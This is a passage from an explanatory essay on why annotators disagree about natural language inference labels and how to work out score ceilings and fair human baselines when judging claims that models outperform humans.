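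Chen and colleagues also suggest that unclear reference explains part of human disagreement. They examined 500 SNLI and 500 MultiNLI pairs, each with 100 votes, and found unclear reference in about 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MultiNLI pairs. The taxonomy of causes lists it for only 17% of its MultiNLI pairs. That figure measures something different from Chen and colleagues' figures, since a sentence can be unclear about whom it refers to without anyone disagreeing about the label.

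Their evidence that unclear reference increases disagreement is weak. They correlate the number of votes for one label with the number for another, and treat a strongly negative correlation as a sign of agreement. But this measure doesn't distinguish unanimity from an almost even split. If all votes go to either neutral or contradiction, the correlation is −1 whether the items split 100–0 and 0–100 or 60–40 and 40–60.

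The published numbers also conflict with Chen and colleagues' claim that people separate contradiction from neutral better when the reference is clear. By their measure, a more negative correlation means better separation, and in SNLI the correlation is −0.23 for clear pairs and −0.61 for unclear ones. Comparing the average entropy of the two groups would be a better test.

### The catch-all neutral label

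Nighojkar and colleagues attribute neutral's low agreement partly to its definition, which varies from "might be correct" in SNLI and MultiNLI to "neither" in Adversarial NLI. They propose splitting the label into one for pairs with strong reasons for both of the other labels and one for pairs with strong reasons for neither. The label for one SNLI pair depends on whether two people in an embrace are facing the same way. They could be face to face, or one could be hugging the other from behind. The annotators reached no majority, so the pair was discarded from SNLI, but Nighojkar and colleagues would keep it as a "conflicting" neutral.

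They tested the idea by training five language models to sort pairs into four classes. In one version, the fourth class held every contested pair, whatever its majority label. In the others, they split one of the three usual labels into a high-agreement class and a low-agreement class. The models always did worst with the class for all contested pairs. This suggests that contested pairs have little in common, which fits the taxonomy's ten causes. But it doesn't show that neutral in particular needs splitting, because splitting entailment or contradiction also worked better than the mixed class.

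Using votes to find conflicting neutrals has another problem. If two people choose entailment and two choose contradiction, each may have seen only one reading and felt sure of it, which is different from one person seeing good reasons for both. Written reasons could distinguish these cases, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators could also give a pair more than one label.

### Negation and quantifiers

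Words such as "not", "every" and "only" might cause disagreement because they change which inferences are valid. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark" because, after "some", replacing a word with a more general one is valid. After "no", the replacement must be more specific, so "No dogs bark" entails "No puppies bark" but not "No animals bark". An annotator who relies on whether two sentences sound alike may get such cases wrong.

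Choi used a program to find these words in 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs with 100 votes each. In 555 of them, the hypothesis contained at least one word that reverses or blocks the usual direction. Those pairs had somewhat higher entropy than the rest. When one pair is drawn at random from each group, the pair with such a word has the higher entropy about 64% of the time.

Even this small difference is uncertain, because the program makes mistakes. Choi checked 300 hypotheses by hand and estimated that about 11% of those flagged contained no relevant word, with an upper limit of 16%. If the wrongly flagged pairs were the most contested ones, an error rate of 14% would be enough to make the difference negligible.

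Grouping pairs by these words explains only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in entropy between pairs. Using all 20 grammatical features that Choi measured raises this to 5.0%. Measurement noise can't account for much of the rest, since 100 votes give a fairly precise entropy for each pair. But all the pairs came from a contested pool, so the share explained could differ in ordinary data.

Choi also found no clear difference in labeling errors. Among pairs with several labels in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, 40% of those with such a word had at least one erroneous label, compared with 33% of the rest. This gap could easily be due to chance.

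### Adding context or a photo

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether giving annotators more context would reduce disagreement, and found that disagreement increased. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word to make a hypothesis. Some raters saw only the two words, others saw the two sentences, and others saw the hypothesis with the full paragraph around the original sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

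For example, raters mostly agreed that "boating" neither implies nor rules out "picnicking". After they read a paragraph about boating on a canal, most leaned towards contradiction, while a smaller group stayed near neutral.

This is more direct evidence than comparisons between datasets that longer texts lower agreement, because the hypothesis is the same with the sentence and the paragraph. It doesn't establish why agreement falls. Paragraphs take more effort to read, and tired or careless raters would also give more varied answers, but their ratings should spread out without forming extra clusters. The change from sentences to paragraphs roughly fits that pattern, since the benefit of fitting more than one curve hardly changed (0.21 and 0.22). The benefit was only 0.11 for single words, so going from words to sentences probably did create new ways to read the pair.

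In the 225 SNLI pairs from Riedler and colleagues, the same five people judged each hypothesis twice, first with the caption as the premise and later with the photo. Average entropy was 0.47 bits with the caption and 0.54 with the photo, a difference of 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15). There is no sign that photos reduced disagreement overall, and they may have increased it slightly.

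Many pairs changed in ways the average doesn't show. Entropy fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85, and on 27 others all five annotators switched from one unanimous label to another. In one pair where entropy rose, the caption reads "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. Everyone chose neutral when they had only the caption. With the photo, one person chose entailment because the man was hunting, two chose contradiction because he was shooting and not posing, and two stayed with neutral.

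Most of the disagreement doesn't look like guessing. On a confidence scale from 1 to 6, people averaged 5.4 on unanimous sentence pairs and about 4.7 on those that split 3–2, though confidence doesn't make a label right. The written reasons also show differences that don't appear in the votes. For sentence pairs where the pattern of disagreement changed, Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of reasons, each pair from the same person. In 157 of them, the person kept the same label for a different reason.

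These results may not apply to SNLI in general, because the researchers picked neutral pairs whose labels a photo might change. People always saw the caption first, which could have influenced how they interpreted the photo.

Riedler and colleagues gave the same tasks to 13 open vision-language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The best two matched the human majority on 91.4% of captions, but the best score on photos was 61.8%. The caption score is less impressive than it looks because most caption pairs are still neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" could score up to about 86%.

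On photos, the models scored 81% to 100% when the majority label was entailment, but only 4% to 42% when it was contradiction. They also did worse on pairs that people disagreed about. Their uncertainty was only weakly related to human disagreement, with a median correlation of 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photos. Larger models might behave differently.

### Would better guidelines remove the disagreement?

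Zaenen and colleagues' early call for tighter rules still has some merit. If annotators disagree because nobody told them whether to assume a shared event or how likely "entailment" has to be, the cause is the instructions rather than the language. Chen and colleagues' labelling suggests that clearer rules can help. They wrote explicit rules about reference and added an "ambiguous" label, and three of them reached a kappa of 0.83 on a sample of 102 claims, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. But they were researchers applying their own rules, and many of their pairs combined texts that were plainly irrelevant to each other.

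Agreement among Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators also improved after review. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once annotators had withdrawn their own errors, and to 0.69 when only labels that the others accepted remained. The second increase is weak evidence, because discarding labels that others reject is bound to raise agreement.

The taxonomy gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement guidelines could resolve. A rule could in principle deal with unclear reference, unclear time, hypotheses that are questions, small additions and misleading word overlap, which together make up 32% of the causes the linguists assigned. Probable but uncertain inferences make up another 32%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a rule can settle those too.

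The slider ratings suggest that clearer instructions might reduce disagreement. Most pairs had a single cluster of ratings, and where people share a judgment but draw the line between labels in different places, telling them where to draw it should help. But the words "definitely true" did not settle where the doctors who labelled MedNLI drew the line. Nighojkar and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal for separating strict from loose readings, arguing that without a clear definition of "strict", annotators would disagree about what it means.

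Guidelines can also remove disagreement without making the labels more useful. A rule that both sentences always describe the same event would make "contradiction" correct for the race-car pair by definition, but a fact-checker would still need "neutral". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski share Manning's worry that strict rules would make the task less natural.

None of these studies randomly gave some annotators detailed guidelines and others brief ones for the same pairs, so how much guidelines affect disagreement is unknown. Better guidelines would probably remove a substantial part of the disagreement, especially over reference and small additions. They seem less likely to help where a word has two ordinary meanings, unless they specify which one to use.

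## Working out the highest score a model could reach

When people disagree about a sentence pair, its gold label depends partly on chance, because another five annotators might have voted differently. No model can predict that part of the result, so the ceiling, which is the best possible model's expected score, is below 100%. Human scores on the same test vary considerably depending on whose answers researchers compare with whose, and a model can beat all of those scores without reaching the ceiling. Papers nonetheless often use "human performance" as a stand-in for it.

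### One person against the others

Individual SNLI annotators match the gold label 89.0% of the time, partly because their own votes help determine it. A model's predictions don't count toward the gold label, so comparing its score with 89.0% puts it at a disadvantage.

A leave-one-out score removes this advantage by comparing each annotator's label with the most common label among the other four. If two labels tie, matching either counts as half a match. The table gives this score for the vote patterns reconstructed earlier from Bowman and colleagues' figures, assuming the same mix of 3–2 and 3–1–1 splits as in Riedler and colleagues' relabelled pairs.

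| Pattern of five votes | Share of SNLI pairs | Individual matches gold label | Individual matches the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0-0 | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-1-0 | 25.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 3-2-0 | 11.5% | 60% | 30% |
| 3-1-1 | 2.7% | 60% | 60% |
| Average over pairs with a gold label | | 89% | 85% |

The whole difference comes from pairs with a 3–2 vote. Holding out one of the three majority voters leaves a 2–2 tie, which counts as half a match, and holding out one of the other two leaves a 3–1 vote against that annotator. Williams and colleagues' published figures for MultiNLI also give a leave-one-out score of about 85%.

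A model's score can be compared with the 85% only after it is recalculated against the same four-vote majorities. Even a model that matched every SNLI gold label would then score only about 96%, because it would also lose points on the 3–2 pairs.

The treatment of ties matters more when there are fewer annotators. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents know when to ask before acting, and three people labelled each of its 156 scenarios. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70 and all differed on 7. On the 149 scenarios with a majority, individual labels match the majority 84% of the time. *DelegationBench* compares each annotator's label with the other two, using only the scenarios on which those two agree, which gives 77% pooled over all three. Counting ties as half instead gives 69%.

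In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) count how many of the remaining annotators the model and the held-out person each agree with on each item, then report how often the model does at least as well as the person. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that gives the same label as everyone else on a unanimous item gets full credit, even though it only ties with each person.

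Even with a fair target, a comparison between a model and people can be unfair. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested their own company's AI agent for sorting patients' home health readings by urgency. In a leave-one-out analysis, the agent caught 97.5% of emergencies, while individual clinicians caught 60.0%. But the agent also rated 22.5% of readings as more urgent than the clinicians' majority rating, and a system that raises more alarms will tend to catch more emergencies. Still, two reviewers supported most of the agent's 17 most extreme escalations.

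### A new panel of five

Another way to set a human baseline is to have a new group of people vote and treat their majority as a single answer. Nangia and Bowman (2019) did this for MultiNLI and eight other language tests in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers through the platform that had supplied MultiNLI's annotators. The workers practised on 20 examples with the answers available, and those who got less than 65% right could not continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items. About 2% of the MultiNLI items had tied votes, and for these the researchers used whichever tied label was more common in the development set.

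The panel's majority matched the gold label on 92.0% of items from the genres in MultiNLI's training data and 92.8% of items from other genres. Each figure is based on at most 500 items, so its margin of error is at least two points. Individual annotators matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, even though their own votes counted toward it. A panel does better because the majority can outvote a member who makes a mistake.

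When all five new workers agreed, they matched the gold label on 98.5% and 99.2% of items. If they were unanimous about as often as the original annotators (58%), the panel must have matched the gold label on only 83% to 84% of the other items. Roughly nine in ten of the panel's misses would then be on items where the workers disagreed.

The model scores in the paper are out of date, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters. BigBird, the best model at the time, scored 87.9% and 87.4%, which was four to five points below the panel but only about one point below the 88.7% for individuals.

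Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative because the workers had so little training. On a test of whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, the panel scored 80.4%. The BERT model scored 89.3% after training on 364,000 examples, but 77.8% after training on only 1,000. The researchers had struggled to write short instructions that fitted the dataset's labels, so the panel's low score partly reflects how hard the labeling conventions were to explain.

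### Agreeing with people more than they agree with one another

Suppose everyone who might label an item forms a population, and a share *p<sub>j</sub>* of them would choose label *j*. Two people drawn at random both choose label *j* with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*². A system that always gives the most common label agrees with a random person whenever that person also chooses it. So

$$P(\text{two people agree}) = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad P(\text{system and person agree}) = \max_j p_j$$

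The system's figure, which is the largest share, can never be lower than the sum of the squared shares, because each *p<sub>j</sub>*² is at most *p<sub>j</sub>* times the largest share and the shares add up to 1. The two figures are equal only if everyone agrees or if all the labels people choose are equally common.

| Shares of the population | Two people agree | System agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|
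| 90/10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 60/40 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Suppose 60% of annotators choose one label for an item and 40% choose another. Two randomly chosen annotators will both pick the popular label 36% of the time and both pick the other label 16% of the time, so they agree 52% of the time. A model that always predicts the most popular label matches a random annotator 60% of the time. It can therefore exceed human agreement without judging any item better than the annotators do as a group.

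Across a dataset, a model's highest possible average agreement with a random annotator lies between the pairwise agreement *A* and its square root. The upper bound holds because pairwise agreement on an item is the sum of the squared shares of annotators choosing each label, which can't be less than the square of the largest share. SNLI's pairwise agreement of 80% implies a limit between 80% and 89%. This limit matters most when a single person supplies the gold label, as for most of MedNLI. The two radiologists in MedNLI's pilot agreed about 85% of the time, which suggests a limit between 85% and 92% if agreement would be similar on the other labels.

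A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another may still have room to improve. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared annotations by 13 language models with their own on tasks from 14 political science studies. The recent models agreed with the three human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. If the coders disagreed because the texts were ambiguous, a model that always found the most popular reading should have agreed with them more often.

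Comparing a model's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two people makes the model look better than it is, because a majority averages out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a model and four people graded the same answers to an image task. The model's weighted kappa with the majority was 0.73, higher than for any pair of people. Its kappa with each person was 0.53 to 0.58, and pairs of people averaged 0.53. In the paper's fairest comparison, the model's correlation with the average of all four people was 0.70, while each person's correlation with the average of the other three was 0.59 to 0.66.

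### The ceiling for a five-vote gold label

A five-person vote often picks the population's favourite label, but not always. If an item has two plausible labels and a share *p* of people prefer the more popular one, that label wins at least three of five votes with probability

$$w = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

At 60/40, this is 0.078 for five votes, 0.259 for four and 0.346 for three, or 68% in total.

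| Population split | Chance that the favourite becomes the gold label |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% |
| 60/40 | 68% |
| 70/30 | 84% |
| 80/20 | 94% |
| 90/10 | 99% |

The best strategy is always to give the favourite, because no other label is more likely to win. So *w* is also the ceiling for that kind of item. Even with the exact population split, a model would on average get 32% of 60/40 items wrong.

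The ceiling for a whole test set is the average of *w*, the probability that the label most people favour becomes the gold label, over all its items. For example, suppose five annotators set each gold label by majority vote in a set of 1,000 items, and people split 90/10 on 700 items and 60/40 on the other 300. A system that always gives the favoured label should match about 694 gold labels in the first group and 205 in the second, for a ceiling of 89.9%. The 300 contested items account for 95 of the 101 expected misses.

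The same invented people and items produce all of these scores:

| Comparison | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Two annotators with each other | 73.0% |
| One annotator with the majority of the other four, ties counting half | 77.3% |
| A new annotator with the gold label | 78.6% |
| The favourite with one annotator | 81.0% |
| One annotator with a gold label that includes their own vote | 84.2% |
| A new panel of five with the gold label | 85.8% |
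| The favourite with the gold label (the ceiling) | 89.9% |

A model that scored 88% on this set would beat every human baseline but still fall below the ceiling. Even the panel scores below the ceiling, because five new people will sometimes vote for the less popular label on an item where the original five chose the more popular one.

The ceiling is an expected score, so a system can exceed it by chance. On these 1,000 items, a system that always gave each item's most popular label among annotators would usually score within about 1.7 points of 89.9%.

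The ceiling also depends on how researchers make the gold labels. With 100 votes per item instead of five, the favourite label would win about 97% of the time on a 60/40 item, although people would disagree just as much. Dropping items without a majority raises the ceiling too. On a 70/20/10 item, the favourite gets at least three of five votes 84% of the time, another label does 7% of the time, and no label does 10% of the time. If researchers discard the items with no majority, as the SNLI researchers did, the ceiling for the 70/20/10 items they keep is 93%.

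For real datasets, nobody knows exactly what share of the population would choose each label for an item, but the available votes give rough limits. Two panels of five can be treated like two annotators, so the ceiling should lie between the rate at which they agree and the square root of that rate. Nangia and Bowman's agreement rates of 92.0% and 92.8% suggest a ceiling of roughly 92% to 96% for MultiNLI. This assumes that both panels have the same voting tendencies, which is only approximately true because the hypothesis's writer cast one of the original five votes.

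Nie and colleagues collected 100 new votes on each of the 1,514 SNLI development pairs with a bare majority, and the majority label changed for a quarter of them. A model that always gave the new majority label would get about 380 of the development set's roughly 9,840 gold labels wrong on these pairs alone. If the new voters resemble the original ones, the ceiling is about 96% or lower.

Both estimates could be too low for a model trained on the same dataset. Writers may word entailments and contradictions in typical ways, and a model could learn to recognise the intended label from the wording, which would help it predict the writer's vote.

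The gold labels can be wrong even when the ceiling is high. If most people misread a sentence, as the 68 annotators arguably did with the Salisbury townsfolk, a model that misreads it the same way is most likely to be marked correct. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) tries to bound a different quantity, accuracy against the oracle label, which is the true label that nobody observes.

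### Is agreement between annotators an upper limit?

Many researchers have treated agreement between annotators as the upper limit on a model's score. Lecture slides from a 2023 UMass course call this "the conventional view" and include a question for students about whether a system could do better.

*Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992) contains an early version of the idea. Such programs work out which sense of a word a writer meant, such as whether "sentence" refers to a prison term or a grammatical unit. In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted uses of 12 nouns by sense and agreed only 68% of the time. A program that ignored context and always chose an ambiguous word's most common sense would be right about 75% of the time. Gale and colleagues argued that, with so little agreement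 between judges, it would be hard to show that any program beat this simple one.

They therefore looked for an easier task and asked five people, including themselves, whether two uses of a word had the same sense. On 82 pairs of uses, the judges matched the majority 96.8% of the time. Like SNLI's 89.0%, this figure counts each judge's own vote in the majority. The judge-by-judge results imply that two judges agreed about 94% of the time.

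Gale and colleagues described a limit on "our ability to measure performance". If judges disagree a lot, a test can't distinguish good systems from better ones. This is a weaker claim than saying no system can agree with the judges more often than the judges agree with one another.

Later papers made the stronger claim that no system can score higher than the level of agreement between annotators. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), quote one that describes average agreement as "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". They and a professional search service looked for a source that established this limit and found none. But they found six papers describing 20 systems that had exceeded it. The median system score was 0.84, and the median agreement was 0.75.

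Those 20 systems are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the scores are F1, which combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Agreement is often reported as kappa, which corrects for chance, while F1 does not. Boguslav and Cohen justify the comparison by noting that the two are equivalent when chance agreement is near zero, as it is when people mark phrases in a long text. That justification doesn't cover one of the studies, which asked people to judge whether speakers in court were lying, because guesses on that task are often right. Whether someone lied also doesn't depend on the annotators' judgments, so their disagreement doesn't limit how well a system could detect lies.

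Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the 20 results aren't noise, because systems scored higher where annotators agreed more (a rank correlation of 0.81). But they had selected only systems that scored above the agreement figure, which alone would produce some correlation. Across all the systems they examined, including those that scored below that figure, the correlation was 0.51.

A contest to extract timelines from clinical notes illustrates the distinction between individual annotators' labels and the final labels decided by an adjudicator. Many systems matched or exceeded the agreement between two annotators, but only a few exceeded the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator.

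Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether a model can score higher against annotators than they score against each other. Simulations avoid the problem of mismatched measures. Each item was a number, and annotators were more likely to answer "yes" to higher numbers. Two annotators split 1,000 training items between them, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels. Over 100 runs, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16.

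The earlier formulas predict almost the same result. Averaged over the simulated items, the sum of the squared shares is about 0.59 (a kappa of 0.17) and the largest share is about 0.67 (a kappa of 0.35). The model scored higher than the annotators because it always gave the more likely answer, and they sometimes didn't.

The two simulated annotators followed the same rule, so they could also be one person labelling the test items twice. A model can therefore agree with a person more often than that person agrees with themselves. It is hard to tell how common this is in practice, because language researchers very rarely report whether annotators repeat their own answers, as *Consistency is Key* (2023) found.

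Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for answering "yes", varied how consistent their answers were, and let them use a second piece of information that the model couldn't see. In some versions the model also answered partly at random. The model still scored higher than the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of 54 combinations, including one in which the annotators' kappa was a respectable 0.61. Different thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. In six of the eight combinations where the model didn't score higher, the hidden information had the most influence.

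The 46 out of 54 isn't an estimate of how often real models win, because the researchers chose the amount of hidden information so that the model would sometimes lose. But the losses show which assumption decides the dispute: whether the model can identify the more popular answer. For an item with two labels, suppose a share *p* of people prefer the favourite and the system picks it with probability *s*. The system agrees with a random person more often than two people agree with each other if

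$$ps + (1-p)(1-s) > p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which, when *p* is above one half, simplifies to *s* > *p*. So the system has to find the crowd's favourite more often than a single annotator does. On 60/40 items, finding it 65% of the time is enough, but on 90/10 items the system must find it more than 90% of the time. Early language models often missed answers that were obvious to almost everyone, so they usually scored below human agreement, which made it look like a ceiling.

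## Testing a claim that a model outperforms humans

Since a model can beat individual annotators just by finding the crowd's favourite label, two percentages side by side are weak evidence that it outperforms humans. Four questions help to check such a claim:

1. Which humans did the researchers test? Experts and non-experts differed by ten points on the same MSciNLI pairs, and a panel's majority usually beats its members.
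2. What does the score measure? An annotator whose own vote helped set the gold label has an advantage over a model.
3. Did both sides answer the same items under the same grading rule, including the rule for ties?
4. How wide is the interval around the difference?

On SNLI, the best model on Stanford's list scores 93.1%. Individual annotators score 89.0%, which is raised by counting their own votes toward the gold label. The annotators' score covers all validated pairs, while the model's covers only the test set. Neither score has a confidence interval.

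The published figures still allow a rough but fair comparison. Annotators match the majority of the other four about 85% of the time. Graded the same way, the model would lose at most about 3.5 points, all of them on 3–2 pairs, and would still score at least 89%. The model therefore predicts other people's labels better than a single annotator does, by at least about four points, but this doesn't show that it is right more often.

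### How much error a human baseline carries

Human baselines usually cover far fewer items than model scores, because people cost money. Nangia and Bowman's panel matched the gold label on 92.0% of about 500 MultiNLI items. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{500}} \approx 0.012$$

so the 95% interval extends about 2.4 points either way, from 89.6% to 94.4%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,800 items. A model's score on 10,000 items has a margin of only about half a point, so most of the uncertainty comes from the human side.

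Testing the model on the same 500 items can narrow the interval, because only the items that one side gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the model alone is right on *b* items and the people alone on *c*, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose that on a 500-item test the panel misses 40 items and the model misses 30, which gives the model a two-point lead. If they miss 28 of the same items, the margin of error on that lead is 1.5 points, and the lead is probably real. If they share 20 misses, the margin is 2.1 points, and if they share only two, it is 3.2, both larger than the lead. Researchers can calculate the margin only if they keep the panel's and the model's answers to each item.

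These margins account for the choice of items but not the choice of people. The three non-experts' scores on MSciNLI varied so much that their average is uncertain by several points, no matter how many pairs they labelled.

*SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a collection of language tests on which models based on BERT trailed people by nearly 20 points. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that Microsoft's DeBERTa model had since passed the human average, scoring 90.3 against 89.8. Many of the human scores in that average came from 100 items each. A rough calculation from the number of items gives the human average a margin of error of more than a point, so the half-point lead could easily be due to chance.

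### Faults in published baselines

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the creators of SuperGLUE and its component tests had measured human performance. At least one of the five best systems then on the leaderboard beat people on six of the ten tests. But people and systems had rarely answered the same items. The table shows four of the tests, with margins of error calculated from the number of items people answered.

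| Test | Items people answered | How their answers were combined | Human score | Margin | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five | 93.6% | ±2.1 | 96.0% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 100, or 3% of the test set | Majority of five | 89.0% | ±6.1 | 92.4% |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 100 | Majority of five | 100% | up to 3 lower | 99.4% |
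| Word meanings (WiC) | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individuals | 80.0% | ±4.5 | 77.7% |

The BoolQ lead is well within the margin of error. The RTE lead of 2.4 points is just outside it, since the margin for the difference is about 2.3 points when it includes the uncertainty in the system's own score. That system was also the best of five, and the top score among several is more likely to have benefited from luck. The next best system scored 94.1%, half a point above the human panel.

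The scoring rules also differed. WiC's 80% is an average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%, so a panel's majority vote would probably have scored higher. On the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, the researchers graded one worker's answer against those of the other workers. Declerck and colleagues think this method probably underestimates human performance. The best system beat the human score there by 8.3 points.

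Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for one of the tests to $23.75 for the six that SuperGLUE's creators ran themselves. On MultiRC, a reading test for which the pay is unknown, people got 18.2% wrong. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have led to careless work. This is plausible, but the tests differ in too many other ways for us to confirm it by comparing them.

Errors in the gold labels can lower the human score too. One MultiRC question asks what changes the motion of an object. The gold labels count "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect, so nobody could get both right by reasoning. In one RTE example, the premise is "in most Pacific countries there are very few women in parliament", the hypothesis is "Women are poorly represented in parliament", and the gold label is entailment. A careful reader might object that the hypothesis doesn't mention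 the Pacific. A model trained on many similar examples may learn that annotators tend to accept such omissions, whereas a new human panel has only short instructions.

Declerck and colleagues recommend properly training and paying annotators, documenting who they were and how their answers were combined, and publishing each annotator's answers. Publishing the individual answers is especially useful, since it would let readers recalculate the human baseline under a different rule for combining them, or find the best annotator's score. Declerck and colleagues also want systems to explain their answers before anyone calls them superhuman. Explanations would help show whether a system had used a shortcut, but a claim about accuracy can be true without them.

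*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in chemistry and biology, includes similar requirements. Developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why.

Many test creators report little about how they measured human performance. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 tests of models that interpret images. Only 49 reports had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Inference tests may have better records, but a time limit matters there too, especially when the documents are 1,600 words long.

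### Accuracy against a label nobody has seen

Even a careful baseline measures agreement with labels that people supplied. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, by Xu, Walder and Xu, gives a method for comparing people and models on their accuracy against the unobserved oracle label instead. Nobody can measure that accuracy directly, but the annotators' votes give an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy, and the model's agreement with the aggregated label gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

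The limit on people follows from the fact that two annotators who are both right must agree. Write *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* for annotator *i*'s label and *ℓ<sub>⋆</sub>* for the oracle label. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, then

$$P(\ell_i = \ell_j) \;\ge\; P(\ell_i = \ell_j = \ell_\star) \;\ge\; P(\ell_i = \ell_\star)\,P(\ell_j = \ell_\star)$$

Averaging over all pairs of *K* annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves, turns the right-hand side into the square of their average accuracy. So

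$$\text{average human accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

This is the strict form of the bound. It is rather loose with few annotators because it includes each annotator's agreement with themselves. With five annotators, a fifth of the terms are automatically 1. Xu and colleagues therefore also use the square root of ordinary pairwise agreement, which leaves those terms out, and show that the two forms converge as the number of annotators grows.

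The second form also holds exactly if the votes on each item come from random members of a large population. The share of people who would give the oracle label can't exceed the share who would give the favourite. Averaged over items, the favourite's share is at most the square root of pairwise agreement, as the previous section showed. This argument holds without the assumption about annotators being right together.

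For the model, let *m* be its label and *g* the aggregated human label. They can match because both are right or because both give the same wrong label:

$$P(m = g) = P(m = g = \ell_\star) + P(m = g \ne \ell_\star)$$

Now assume that when the human label is wrong, the model gives the true label at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Then the last term is at most the chance that the model is right and the human label is wrong, which gives

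$$P(m = g) \;\le\; P(m = \ell_\star = g) + P(m = \ell_\star \ne g) = P(m = \ell_\star)$$

A model's ordinary accuracy score is therefore a minimum for its true accuracy, as long as the assumption holds.

The human bound on the SNLI test set is 0.879, or 0.904 in its strict form. A 2018 model that scored 0.899 exceeds only the first bound. SemBERT, a 2020 model, scored 0.919 and exceeds both, as does a 2021 model that scored 0.931.

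The paper's description of the data suggests that the human bounds cover all 10,000 test pairs, including the roughly 2% that have no gold label and are not used to score models. If so, leaving out those pairs would raise the bounds to about 0.885 and 0.91. SemBERT would still pass, but its lead in the strict form of the test would fall to about one point.

Xu and colleagues also calculate the confidence that such a lead isn't a sampling accident. They use Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of *N* independent scores between 0 and 1 exceeds its true value by *t* or more with probability at most exp(−2*Nt*²). For SemBERT they report a confidence of at least 0.9999, based on the 0.879. The same formula with 0.904 gives only about 0.71. But Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, and ordinary standard errors give the 1.5-point lead a margin of about 0.6 points. Sampling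 error is therefore a minor concern on SNLI compared with the assumptions.

A model's lead over humans is less certain on a smaller test set. On sentences labelled as positive or negative, a model scored 0.971 against a human bound of 0.939. The test set has only 1,821 sentences, and the published confidence in that lead is 0.62.

### When the certificate can be wrong

If annotators share mistakes, the upper bound on human accuracy still holds, because the mistakes raise both their agreement and the bound. The lower bound on the model's accuracy may fail, because a model that learned from annotators' labels may also have learned their mistakes, in which case its agreement with them overstates its accuracy.

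A system can pass this test and still be less accurate than the average annotator, as the 1,000 invented items from the previous section show. People split 90/10 on 700 items and 60/40 on the other 300. Two people agree 73.0% of the time, so the human bound is 0.854, or 0.885 in the strict form. A system that always gives the majority label scores 0.899, which exceeds both. If the majority label is wrong on all 300 of the 60/40 items and right on the rest, the average annotator is right 75% of the time and the system only 70%.

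This requires the annotators' most common label to be wrong on most of the items they disagree about. In the same example, the system is less accurate than the average annotator only if that label is wrong on about 240 or more of the 300 items. If the most common label is usually right, the system is more accurate, because individual annotators often choose a different one.

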